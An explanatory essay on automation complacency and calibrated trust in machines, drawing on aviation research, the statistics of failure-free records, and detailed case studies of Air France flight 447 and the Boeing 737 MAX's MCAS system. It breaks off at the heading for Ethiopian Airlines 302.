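Parasuraman and Manzey claim that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that people cannot overcome it "with simple practice". The first part has good support, both from the airline pilots and from air traffic controllers. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced controllers with a device that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the device missed a conflict, considerably fewer controllers noticed the conflict than when they worked without the device.

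Expertise can still make a difference. In a 1998 comparison, pilots with about 440 hours of flying experience noticed more automation failures than non-pilots, though both groups showed complacency. But 440 hours is little by airline standards, and more experience may not help further. Jovchevski and colleagues report that among the professional pilots in Mosier's study, the more experienced were more prone to omission errors.

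*Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) offers a possible reason. A pilot looking out of the window judges height and distance from many imperfect cues, and years of practice make this quick and intuitive, so an experienced pilot can see when it "looks right" to start descending. Cockpit screens usually show exact numbers, so the pilot must instead check that the numbers are consistent with one another and with what the aircraft should be doing. This takes deliberate reasoning, and a pilot who glances at the screens for a general impression can miss the one setting that does not fit. Mosier's argument implies that some of an expert's fastest and most trusted habits are unsuitable for checking automation.

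The constant group in the gauge experiment had two hours of practice and did not recover, even after the automation had obviously failed. Two hours is a short time, but more practice may not help either, because routine work with a machine that rarely fails mostly gets people used to not needing to check.

The 2010 review also states that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is accurate if "prevent" means eliminate, but instruction can reduce the bias. Skitka's students made a third fewer commission errors after learning about such errors. Another approach is to let trainees experience automation failures.

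### How people come to trust a machine

John Lee and Neville Moray found that reliance on automation depends on self-confidence as well as trust, as it did with the route-planning aid mentioned earlier. In the early 1990s they had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant, where they could control the equipment by hand or leave it to the automation. *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation* (1994) reported that people generally used the automation when they trusted it more than their own manual control, and worked by hand when the opposite was true.

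Reliance can therefore increase even if the operator's opinion of the machine stays the same. Suppose an operator rates her trust in a controller at 7 out of 10 and her own skill at 8, so she works by hand. After a year in another job, she feels rusty and rates her skill at 5. Her trust in the controller is still 7, so she now leaves it on and gets even less practice.

People do not necessarily start out complacent. *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, cites work by Lee and Moray and by Victor Riley showing that operators strongly prefer to keep manual control even when they could automate a task. In their own experiment, students who could choose when to turn on the automation managed their resources worse than students who had the same pattern of switches without controlling it. Deciding when to rely on a machine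 takes attention away from other tasks.

People can also lose trust in a machine too easily. Researchers use the term algorithm aversion for the tendency to reject a program's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still does better than a person. In the experiments on complacency, people often did not notice the machine's mistakes, which may be why they kept trusting it too much.

Lee and See, whose 2004 review popularised the idea of calibrated trust, identified three kinds of information that trust can draw on. Performance is what the machine has done so far, process is how it works, and purpose is what its designers built it to do. Past performance is the easiest to observe, but an operator also needs to understand the process to predict what will happen in new conditions. The Royal Majesty's officers had often seen the equipment work well. They also knew that DR meant dead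 reckoning, but apparently not that the autopilot would accept dead-reckoned positions as if they came from satellites.

A person's trust can match a machine's average reliability and still be of little use. Lee and See added two requirements: resolution, which is how closely trust follows changes in the machine's reliability, and specificity, which is whether trust applies to a particular part or moment. Suppose a positioning device is right 99 percent of the time in open country and 60 percent of the time among tall buildings, and a driver spends a tenth of her time in the city. The device is right about 95 percent of the time overall. If she trusts it that much everywhere, she will trust it slightly too little in the country and far too much in the city.

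### What a failure-free record proves

If each use of a machine has the same independent chance *p* of failure, the probability that it works *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. For a machine that has worked *n* times without failing, setting this probability to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. When *n* is large, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

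After 1,000 uses without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. A machine with that failure rate would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of getting through 1,000 uses without failing. The user would need about 30,000 uses without a failure to lower the bound to 1 in 10,000.

The bound also applies only to conditions like those the machine has already worked in. If a delivery drone has made 1,000 safe flights but only ten in strong wind, the upper bound on its failure rate in strong wind is about 26 percent. (With so few flights, the exact formula is more accurate than 3/*n*.) The Royal Majesty's receiver had often lost its signal for a few minutes near port, but the officers could learn little from that about what would happen if it lost the signal for a day and a half at sea.

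Uses count towards *n* only if the user would have noticed a failure. Suppose someone checks a program's first 100 results carefully, finds no errors, and accepts the next 900 without looking. If errors can be noticed only by checking, *n* is 100 and the upper bound on the error rate is still about 3 percent. But the user remembers 1,000 uses without trouble, and will probably feel surer after each one. Without checks, the user also no longer gets evidence that could show whether it was a mistake to stop checking.

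The more a failure would waste, the more evidence a user needs before it makes sense to stop checking. A check that always finds the fault is worth making if the probability of failure multiplied by the time lost exceeds the time the check takes. In the earlier example, an unnoticed failure wasted 1,000 hours, or 60,000 minutes, and a check took one minute, so checking is worthwhile unless the failure rate is below 1 in 60,000. By the rule of three, the user would need about 180,000 checked runs without a failure to be confident that the rate is that low.

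A less cautious user could estimate the failure rate with Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance that the next run will fail at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* successful runs. That user would still need to check about 60,000 runs.

If a failure wasted only ten minutes, checking would be worthwhile only if more than 1 in 10 runs failed, and about 30 good runs would be enough to justify stopping. Checking less can therefore be rational, but the habit becomes dangerous when the stakes rise. Someone who has stopped checking a tool on ten-minute jobs may start using it on a 1,000-hour project. The tool is as reliable as before, but the record of good runs needed to justify skipping the check is 6,000 times longer.

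Whether a check is worth making also depends on how many failures it catches. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and a loss of 1,000 hours per failure, a perfect check saves six minutes on average. A check that catches only one failure in ten saves 36 seconds, so it is not worth making if it takes a minute. Telling people to make such a check more often would be a poor remedy. The Royal Majesty's hourly chart positions came from the receiver itself, so they could not have revealed its error.

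### Moray's objection

The main objection to the research on complacency is that a missed failure does not show that someone was complacent. Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued this in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). A person with several displays can look at only one at a time, and the best schedule for checking them depends on how often each display needs attention and how serious a miss would be. Even someone who followed the best possible schedule would miss some failures. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out the optimal rate of checking and show that the operator checked less often.

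The faults in the gauge experiment lasted ten seconds. If the best schedule allowed one brief look at each gauge every 20 seconds, a participant who followed it perfectly would still miss half the faults. The researchers had also told participants to focus on tracking and fuel, and did not say how much a missed fault mattered compared with an error on those tasks, so the constant group may simply have been following instructions.

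The varying group had the same instructions as the constant group, did equally well on the other tasks, and caught many more faults. People could therefore monitor better without doing measurably worse at their other work, which is a good answer to the claim that the constant group had no attention to spare. But the experiment did not measure where people looked or how hard they worked, so it could not rule out that the varying group was checking more than it needed to.

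Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, came closer to meeting the objection. They gave 24 participants a simulated process plant and an aid that diagnosed its faults. They recorded how much information participants looked at before accepting a diagnosis, rather than inferring checking from missed failures, and compared it with the amount needed to verify the diagnosis. Participants checked too little to verify the diagnoses fully, and those who followed a false diagnosis tended to have checked the least. But full verification is still not quite Moray's standard, since the best policy may be to verify only some diagnoses if checking takes time from other work.

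The objection also affects who deserves blame. Jovchevski and colleagues would not count an error as automation bias if the operator had an unreasonable workload. If an operator has too many displays to watch, missing one may reflect the employer's decision about how many people to hire.

Moray's standard is hard to apply outside a laboratory, because nobody knows the exact failure rate of a machine that has hardly ever failed. Sometimes a rough figure is enough to show that checking is worthwhile. The grounding of the Royal Majesty cost about $7 million. Even if only one voyage in 10,000 had such a failure, the expected loss would be $700 per voyage. Comparing the GPS and Loran-C readings once an hour from Bermuda to Boston would have taken an officer perhaps half an hour.

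## Air France flight 447 and confusion over cockpit modes

Checking a machine more often helps only if its displays show what it is doing. The Royal Majesty's receiver changed mode almost silently when a cable broke, and the flight computers on airliners of that period changed modes many times in an ordinary flight. Sarter and Woods spent much of the 1990s studying how well pilots kept track of these changes. The problems they described recurred on Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard.

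### Modes that change without a command

An airliner's flight management system steers the aircraft along a programmed route and controls its climbs and descents. Pilots choose among its modes, for instance to descend at a set rate or at a set angle, but the system also changes modes by itself. When a pilot commands a climb to 35,000 feet, the autopilot climbs, switches to a mode that levels the aircraft off, and then to one that holds the altitude. A line of abbreviations on the main display shows the current modes, and pilots have to read it to know that a mode has changed.

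Woods and Sarter call these indirect mode changes. They depend on the pilot's earlier entries, the sensor readings, and the system's internal logic, so a pilot who misunderstands any of these may not expect the next change. They paraphrase one pilot as saying, "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in."

Most of the airline pilots in Woods and Sarter's simulator study misunderstood some part of the system, and training partly explains why. Some training managers told the researchers that they taught a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest on airline flights.

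These misunderstandings seldom caused accidents, but Woods and Sarter worried about a type of accident they called "going sour", in which the crew and the automation turn a minor, recoverable problem into a disaster through a series of small misjudgements. Trouble also gives the crew more information to process, so a confusing interface creates the most work when they are short of time.

### Blocked probes and a change of flight law

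Flight 447 was an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. At about 2:02 am (all times are UTC), the captain went to rest, as captains routinely did on long flights, and left two co-pilots in charge. The one flying, in the right-hand seat, was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours. The other was 37 and had 6,547. This account mostly follows the *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau.

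An airliner calculates its airspeed partly from the pressure of the air entering forward-facing tubes called pitot probes. The A330 has three probes, each supplying a separate speed calculation. This protects against a fault in one of them, but high-altitude ice crystals can block all three at once. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

At 2:10:05 the computers detected that the measured speeds were unreliable, and the autopilot disconnected. The automatic thrust control disconnected a few seconds later. The aircraft also changed from normal law to alternate law. These laws are the rules the computers use to turn a pilot's movements of the side-stick, a small joystick, into movements of the control surfaces on the wings and tail.

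The difference between the laws matters most near a stall. A wing's lift increases with its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. Past a critical angle, lift falls and the aircraft stalls. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose. In normal law the computers keep the angle of attack below the critical value, so the aircraft will not stall even if the pilot holds the stick all the way back. In alternate law the pilots get a stall warning instead of that protection, so the same stick movement can cause a fatal stall.

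Alternate law also made the aircraft harder to control in roll, because the stick now moved the roll controls directly. Pitch control felt much as before. In a conventional aircraft, a pilot who slows down while holding altitude has to pull back more and more, which gives a physical warning of a stall. The A330 in alternate law needed no extra pull. The BEA thought this could have contributed to the pilot's failure to recognise the stall.

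### Forty-six seconds

The pilot flying took the controls as the aircraft rolled to the right. He moved the stick almost from stop to stop to level the wings and also pulled it back, raising the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute. In a BEA simulation without his inputs, the aircraft gradually rolled to the left, but its pitch (the angle of its nose to the horizon) and altitude changed only a little.

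The investigators could understand why the pilot first pulled back on the stick. The autopilot's disconnection startled him, and the blocked probes had made his altimeter show a false loss of about 300 feet. The investigators could not establish why he kept pulling. Before the disconnection, he had wanted to climb above the clouds, and he may have been concentrating so hard on the roll that he neglected the pitch.

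A steep climb at that height uses up speed quickly. If the engines only balance the drag, the aircraft climbs by losing kinetic energy, so its speed *v* after a climb of height *h* satisfies *v*² = *v*₀² − 2*gh*, where *v*₀ is the starting speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. An aircraft flying at 460 knots that climbs 3,000 feet this way slows to about 380 knots. Lift depends on the square of the speed, so at the same angle of attack the wing would produce only about two-thirds as much. Flight 447 climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, and when the climb began its engines were producing less thrust than level flight required. It had little margin before the climb, because the angle of attack at cruising speed is only about 1.5 degrees below the value that sets off the stall warning.

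The other co-pilot noticed the false speeds after 11 seconds and the climb soon afterwards. He told his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying agreed and lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. At 2:10:51, 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying set the engines to full thrust and pulled the nose up again.

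By then the probes were clearing. The left-hand speed display had been wrong for 29 seconds. About 15 seconds after the stall warning started, all three displayed speeds agreed at around 185 knots. The original fault had lasted about a minute. The crew still had more than three minutes before the aircraft hit the sea, but they never identified the stall.

### Warnings and instructions that conflicted

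The stall warning consisted of a synthetic voice saying "Stall, stall", a cricket-like sound and a general warning light. It sounded for 54 seconds and stopped at about the time the captain returned to the cockpit, although the stall was getting worse. The angle of attack now exceeded 40 degrees, and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute.

The stall warning stopped because the computers treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid if all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots. The angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to work, so the rule prevents false alarms. But at such a steep angle the pitot probes no longer faced the oncoming air, so the measured speeds fell far below the real one and the rule switched off the warning during an extreme stall.

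When the pilot flying pushed the nose down about half a minute later, the measured speeds became valid and the warning came back. Someone who did not know that the aircraft was stalled could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the problem. But the warning did not always follow nose-down inputs. It started ten times after 2:11:45, and the BEA linked two of those starts to nose-up inputs. The BEA thought that the warning's switching on and off made it considerably harder for the captain to understand the situation, although by then it was probably too late to recover.

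Ice had also cut short the first stall warnings. The angle of attack that triggers the warning depends on the aircraft's speed, and the falsely low speed readings raised it to about 10 degrees. So in the first few seconds of the emergency, the pilots heard two fragments of a warning that should have lasted several seconds, and one pilot asked, "What is that?"

The flight director was wrongly guiding the pilots to climb. Its two green bars on each pilot's main display show where to put the nose and wings to follow the selected path. The bars disappeared when the airspeed readings became inconsistent, but nobody had switched the flight director off, so they came back whenever two readings agreed. At 2:10:26 they returned in a mode that aimed for a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, roughly what the aircraft was already doing. When they settled at 2:10:47, the target was a climb of 1,400 feet per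 minute.

This was an indirect mode change of the kind Woods and Sarter had described. Before the emergency, the bars had shown how to hold the cruising altitude. Only the line of abbreviations showed that they now meant something else, and neither pilot read the new mode aloud. The BEA thought the pilot flying had probably tried to follow the bars, possibly believing that they would keep him at cruising altitude. Their reappearance may also have made them more believable, because it suggested that the system had valid data again.

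The A330's two side-sticks move independently, and the BEA noted that one pilot cannot easily observe the other's inputs. On many other airliners the pilots' control columns are linked, so when one pilot pulls, the other can see and feel it. At 2:11:37 the left-hand pilot announced that he was taking control and did so, but his colleague took it back almost immediately without saying anything. About two minutes later both were moving their sticks at the same time.

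### What the crew needed to see

The computers had already detected much of what the crew needed to know. The aircraft went into alternate law after a check detected a sudden drop in several measured speeds, and Airbus had designed that check to detect blocked probes. But the ECAM, the central screen that lists faults and the procedures for handling them, showed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of law, and not that the airspeeds were unreliable. Messages replaced one another rapidly as the other co-pilot tried to read them. One gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have led the crew to think the danger was flying too fast.

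A message that the computers had rejected the airspeed readings could have directed the pilots to the right procedure, which was to switch off the flight director and set a known pitch and thrust. They would also have needed a clear sign that stall protection was gone. Later, the most useful number would have been the angle of attack, which the computers used to trigger the stall warning but did not display. The pilots could see that the nose was about 15 degrees above the horizon, which normally means a climb. They had to combine this with the rate of descent to realise that the air was hitting the wing at a steep angle from below.

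Alarms made it harder for the crew to think. A tone indicating that the aircraft had left its selected altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began, and nobody cancelled it. The BEA cited research showing that people with a heavy workload can fail to notice a sound, especially if it conflicts with what they see. It also noted that the stall warning had no dedicated visual signal once the computers stopped showing the stall speed.

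The pilot flying may have thought the aircraft was going too fast. He said he had the impression "we have speed", reduced the engines to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. The shaking of a stall may have seemed to confirm this, because many pilots associate vibration with excessive speed. He may also have believed, as many pilots did, that an Airbus could not stall. That was true in normal law, so he may have been applying what he knew about one mode to another.

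### Whether automation had eroded the pilots' skills

Many people took the crash as proof that pilots had forgotten how to fly by hand. The co-pilot at the controls had flown 368 hours in the previous six months but made only 16 landings. His first stick movements looked like the overcorrections that Bainbridge had predicted from operators who were out of practice.

The best-known test of this idea is *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), by Stephen Casner and colleagues. They had 16 airline pilots fly routine and non-routine scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation, graded their performance, and asked what they were thinking about. The pilots' skill at scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with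 the mental tasks of manual flying, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on these tasks.

The study by Casner and colleagues fits the last three minutes of flight 447 well, when recovery depended on realising that the aircraft had stalled. It fits the first seconds less well, since the pilot's handling was clearly poor. But the study tested whether pilots had kept skills they once had, and the flight 447 co-pilots had probably never learned to fly by hand at high altitude, where the air is thin and small movements have large effects. The BEA found that they had no training in it. The right-hand pilot was also dealing with an unfamiliar roll response, at night, after a shock.

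"Deskilling" therefore only partly describes what automation did here. As Bainbridge feared for plant operators, the pilots may never have acquired the skill, because the autopilot always flies that part of the trip. More practice at ordinary landings would do little to teach it. The study included only 16 pilots, so some loss of handling skill is also possible, particularly in conditions that were not tested.

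### Other crews with the same fault

The strongest evidence on whether to blame the crew, their training or the aircraft comes from other flights. The BEA studied 13 incidents in which Airbus A330s or A340s lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. The records showed no sign that any of the 13 crews had followed the unreliable-airspeed procedure, even its first steps, which pilots were supposed to know by heart. The stall warning sounded in nine incidents. Crews who had experienced similar events often said that the warning surprised them and that they doubted it. Some had not used the procedure because they were certain the speeds were wrong, rather than "unreliable".

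Crews on other flights were therefore confused too, but all 13 aircraft stayed within safe limits, and their altitude generally varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. Their pilots kept the nose near its cruising position or descended. This counts against blaming the displays alone, because those crews coped with very similar ones. The big difference on flight 447 was the prolonged pull on the stick.

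But 13 incidents that ended safely are weak evidence that crews would reliably cope. By the formula used earlier for failure-free records, they are compatible with a disaster rate of about one in five. A TAM airline flight had also come closer to trouble in 2003. After its probes iced over, both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them all the way. When the stall warnings sounded, they pushed the nose down hard, and the aircraft stayed within 600 feet of its altitude.

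Training had not prepared the pilots for what happened. All three had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the most recent training season, but without the stream of ECAM messages that came in the real event. They had practised stalls at around 10,000 feet, knowing one was coming. The pilot flying chose full thrust with the nose at about 12 degrees, which resembled the procedure for a stall warning just after takeoff.

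The crew's organisation made the emergency worse. The captain had implicitly put the less experienced co-pilot in charge, and the other co-pilot gradually took over without either of them saying so. Neither clearly told the other what he was trying to do. Better teamwork might have saved the flight, but the design was safe only if a startled crew could recognise a fault the aircraft had not identified and recall the procedure within seconds. Boeing later made similar assumptions about pilots of the 737 MAX.

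Manufacturers often resist such conclusions. When Woods and Sarter confronted designers with similar breakdowns, the designers replied that the system had "performed as designed" and that the pilots had behaved erratically. Most of flight 447's automation worked as designed, which is why the design itself needed examining. The stall warning followed its 60-knot rule, and the flight director came back when its data seemed valid.

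### The French courts

French courts took almost 17 years to convict Airbus and Air France. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but an appeal chamber sent both companies to trial. The trial court acquitted them in April 2023. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the court thought the companies had been imprudent but found no indisputable causal link to the accident.

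Prosecutors appealed, and the Paris Court of Appeal heard the case from September to November 2025. On 21 May 2026 it convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

The court's list of faults, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), attributes four to Airbus. The judges held that an ECAM message in the first seconds explaining the origin of the failure would have allowed the crew to react properly, and that Airbus should have introduced one after the first incidents involving all three probes. They also faulted Airbus for not introducing a stall recovery procedure before the accident, for rating the probe failure "major" instead of "hazardous", and for not keeping airlines informed. They found that Air France had trained its pilots inadequately and made too little use of its own crews' reports of icing incidents in 2008 and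 2009.

The two courts disagreed about how certain it was that better information would have changed the outcome. The appeal judges held that each fault had contributed to the deaths indirectly but certainly. That is a strong claim to make about the missing message, since some earlier crews knew their speeds were wrong and still did not use the procedure. A message that also listed the procedure's first steps would probably have helped more.

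DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the court as calling the companies "solely and entirely responsible". The court was deciding whether the pilots' mistakes excused the companies. The BEA included the pilots' inappropriate inputs among the events that led to the crash, but it was explaining the accident and explicitly did not assign blame, so its account need not conflict with the judgment. The pilots' union SNPL, which had joined the case to speak for pilots, welcomed the judgment in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) as a rejection of the idea that isolated human error had caused the disaster.

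Both companies said they would appeal. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus announced it would appeal to the Court of Cassation, which reviews questions of law, and pointed out that the ruling contradicted the prosecutors' submissions and the earlier acquittal.

### Changes to equipment and training

Work on the probes began on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash, when Airbus and Air France started modifying aircraft, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The European regulator, EASA, had reviewed the icing incidents and decided not to make new probes mandatory. After the accident Air France replaced the probes throughout its fleet, according to razomua.media's *17 years after AF447 disaster*.

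Better probes make this failure rarer, so fewer pilots will have experienced it. The BEA therefore looked beyond the probes and issued 41 recommendations on subjects including cockpit design, pilot training, simulators and how captains hand over command. It questioned whether flight-director bars should reappear automatically, and saw possible benefits in a stall warning that works at all measured speeds.

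Manufacturers and regulators also changed how pilots learn to handle stalls. Older training had emphasised adding power and losing as little altitude as possible. Under the procedures that manufacturers adopted after the accident, pilots lower the nose first, even if they lose altitude. In 2013 the FAA required US airlines to train pilots in full stalls as well as approaches to stalls, and gave them until 2019 to comply. Simulators needed upgrades because most could not realistically reproduce how an airliner behaves once it has stalled.

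## The Boeing 737 MAX and its assumptions about pilots

When Boeing's engineers designed the 737 MAX, a new version of a short-haul jet that regulators first approved in 1967, they assumed that airline pilots would recognise a fault within seconds and recall the right procedure, as the crew of flight 447 had needed to do. Two of the new aircraft crashed within five months, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case one faulty sensor caused an automatic system to push the nose down repeatedly. The officers of the Royal Majesty had trusted their equipment too much, but here the misplaced confidence was mainly that of the designers, who relied on pilots to back up a system that most pilots had never heard of.

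### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in redesigned housings, and these tended to push the nose up further at a high angle of attack. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this and improve the handling, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust the stabilizer's angle, which they call trimming, so that the aircraft holds its pitch without a constant push or pull on the control column. On the 737 they trim with electric switches on the control wheel. If the stabilizer is badly out of position, the pilot has to pull hard on the column to keep the aircraft level.

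MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps (wing extensions used for take-off and landing) retracted. If the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for up to about ten seconds. When the measured angle fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer back. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they let go, MCAS started again. In a real near-stall, lowering the nose brings the reading down and the system stops. If the sensor is stuck at a high reading, MCAS starts another cycle after each correction by the pilot.

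The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. The sensors stick out from the fuselage near the nose, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. CNN counted at least 216 US reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment, according to the *Final Committee Report* written in 2020 by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

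MCAS was originally less dangerous. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees and acted only if both the angle of attack and the G-force were high, so a bad angle-of-attack reading alone would not have triggered it. In March 2016, a year before the FAA approved the aircraft, test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Boeing then extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

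Boeing had already built a safer MCAS for a US Air Force refuelling tanker. The tanker's version used at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation. Pilots could also stop it by pulling back on the column, which did not stop MCAS on the MAX.

### What Boeing left out of the cockpit and the manuals

A few hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. He described it as "completely transparent to the flight crew" and said it operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed. The House committee could not establish whether anyone had told the chief technical pilot about the redesign.

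His argument was reasonable as long as MCAS worked. Pilots rarely come close to a stall, and a system that only smooths the handling there may not need space in a crowded manual. But a faulty sensor could trigger MCAS on any flight, and pilots would then need to know that it existed, what set it off, and that extending the flaps would stop it.

The MAX was also meant to display the message "AOA DISAGREE" when its two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. Because of a software error, the message worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which most airlines had not bought. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and left the correction for a later software update. Boeing did not tell airlines until after the Lion Air crash.

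A working alert might not have saved either flight, since it would not have mentioned MCAS or told the pilots what to do first. But it could have helped before Lion Air 610 took off, because the same aircraft had flown with the same bad sensor the previous evening. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators told the victims' families Boeing had not developed the alert correctly. The earlier crew therefore never saw the one message that could have directed mechanics to the sensor.

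### The four-second assumption

To get an airliner approved, the manufacturer lists what could fail and rates how bad each failure would be. The rating determines how unlikely the failure has to be and how much redundancy the design needs. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning it could increase the crew's workload or reduce their control. The two worse ratings are "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Under FAA guidance, no single component failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor.

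Boeing justified the milder rating with four assumptions about pilots, which the NTSB lists from the safety assessment. Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it by using the controls in the normal way. This would take no exceptional skill or strength. They would immediately retrim to relieve the force on the column. They would also follow the procedures they had memorised. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance.

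Boeing tested the failure in a simulator by making the stabilizer move as MCAS would have moved it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt the column get heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the broken sensor, which would have set off several other warnings at the same time. The test therefore measured how pilots respond to an isolated, easily identified fault.

According to the House committee, FAA guidance assumed that pilots would recognise a runaway stabilizer, in which the trim motor keeps running, and complete the procedure within four seconds. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS failure the same way. The committee quotes the JATR (2019), an international regulators' review of the certification, which found no studies to support the FAA's figures for recognition and reaction times.

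Boeing had evidence that four seconds could be too short. In a simulator session in 2012, one test pilot, working with a colleague, stopped the unwanted movement in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic. An engineer asked in an email whether to design for the more severe rating, on "the assumption that not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". Boeing kept the less severe one. Six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 repeated the result, but the committee found no evidence that anyone gave it to the FAA. The MAX's chief project engineer, who had approved MCAS, told the committee's staff that he had not known about the slow response, that MCAS relied on a single sensor, or that it could activate repeatedly.

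This test showed that a professional test pilot could be slow to recognise the fault even without the other alarms. It does not show that the accident crews had only ten seconds, because the simulated aircraft was in a steep, tightening turn, where a slow response is much more dangerous than in a normal climb, and the Lion Air crew fought MCAS for several minutes.

The assumption also had to be true of nearly every crew. Regulators conventionally allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. If MCAS activates wrongly once in 100,000 hours and the aircraft crashes whenever the crew responds badly, no more than one crew in 10,000 can respond badly without exceeding the catastrophic limit. Two test pilots in a simulator are far too few to establish that.

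Other engineers noticed parts of the problem. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his trim inputs, another engineer wrote that he did not think it was a safety matter, "other than the pilot could fight the MCAS input" and end up badly out of trim. Attendees at a meeting two days later concluded that MCAS had a small effect compared with that of the other systems that would react to a bad reading, and that no redesign was needed. Boeing's engineers and test pilots also judged repeated activations no worse than a single one.

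The Lion Air crash investigators tried repeated activations in a simulator and disagreed with Boeing about them. After two activations that the pilot did not counter, the control column became too heavy to move. Boeing told the NTSB that its pilots had re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after the 2016 redesign and left the rating unchanged. But according to AirlineRatings, the Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had not tested the full 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement or repeated false activations. In the four seconds Boeing allowed for a response, the redesigned system could move the stabilizer about one degree, more than the original version's maximum.

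### Lion Air 610

The day before the crash, a mechanic in Bali fitted a second-hand angle-of-attack sensor that a repair firm in Florida had rebuilt. It was miscalibrated and read about 20 degrees too high.

The next crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta that evening. The captain's stick shaker, a motor that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started at take-off and continued for the whole flight. After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. They countered it several times before the captain turned off the electric trim with two cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned, so he turned it off again and the crew used the manual trim wheel for the rest of the flight. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat had recognised what was happening and helped them. They landed safely.

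The captain told an engineer that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. But according to a summary of the Indonesian findings in the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, nobody recorded the continuous stick shaker or the use of the runaway-stabilizer procedure in the aircraft's log. So the next morning's crew did not know what had solved the problem.

Flight 610 took off on 29 October with 189 people aboard, and the same faulty reading recurred. The captain's stick shaker started again, and his displays showed a lower speed and altitude than the first officer's. One sensor caused all of this because the aircraft's computers also use angle of attack to correct their speed and altitude measurements. The first officer asked air traffic control what altitude and speed the radar showed.

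Once the flaps were up, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for ten seconds. The pilots trimmed it back, and about five seconds later MCAS moved it again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which disabled MCAS. Since their manual did not mention the system, they could not know why the trouble had stopped, and they retracted the flaps again. MCAS activated more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The pilots countered each movement, but the last few only partly, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea.

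These pilots responded correctly to each movement, as Boeing had expected, but did not conclude that the movements were one continuing failure that called for the cutout switches. Boeing expected a continuous runaway to be obvious, but MCAS stopped whenever the pilots trimmed against it, so each correction seemed to work.

### The warning before the second crash

On 7 November the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual describing the symptoms of a false angle-of-attack reading. It told pilots to use the runaway-stabilizer procedure and leave the switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight.

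In December the FAA assessed the risk of another crash and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing revised the software. In the assessment, which became public at a House hearing a year later, the FAA estimated that there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not correct the design. The FAA counted on the new instructions to keep the risk acceptable in the meantime, which again meant relying on pilots to compensate for MCAS. An expert panel later reviewed the FAA's method for Congress and recommended substantial changes, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

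### Ethiopian Airlines 302

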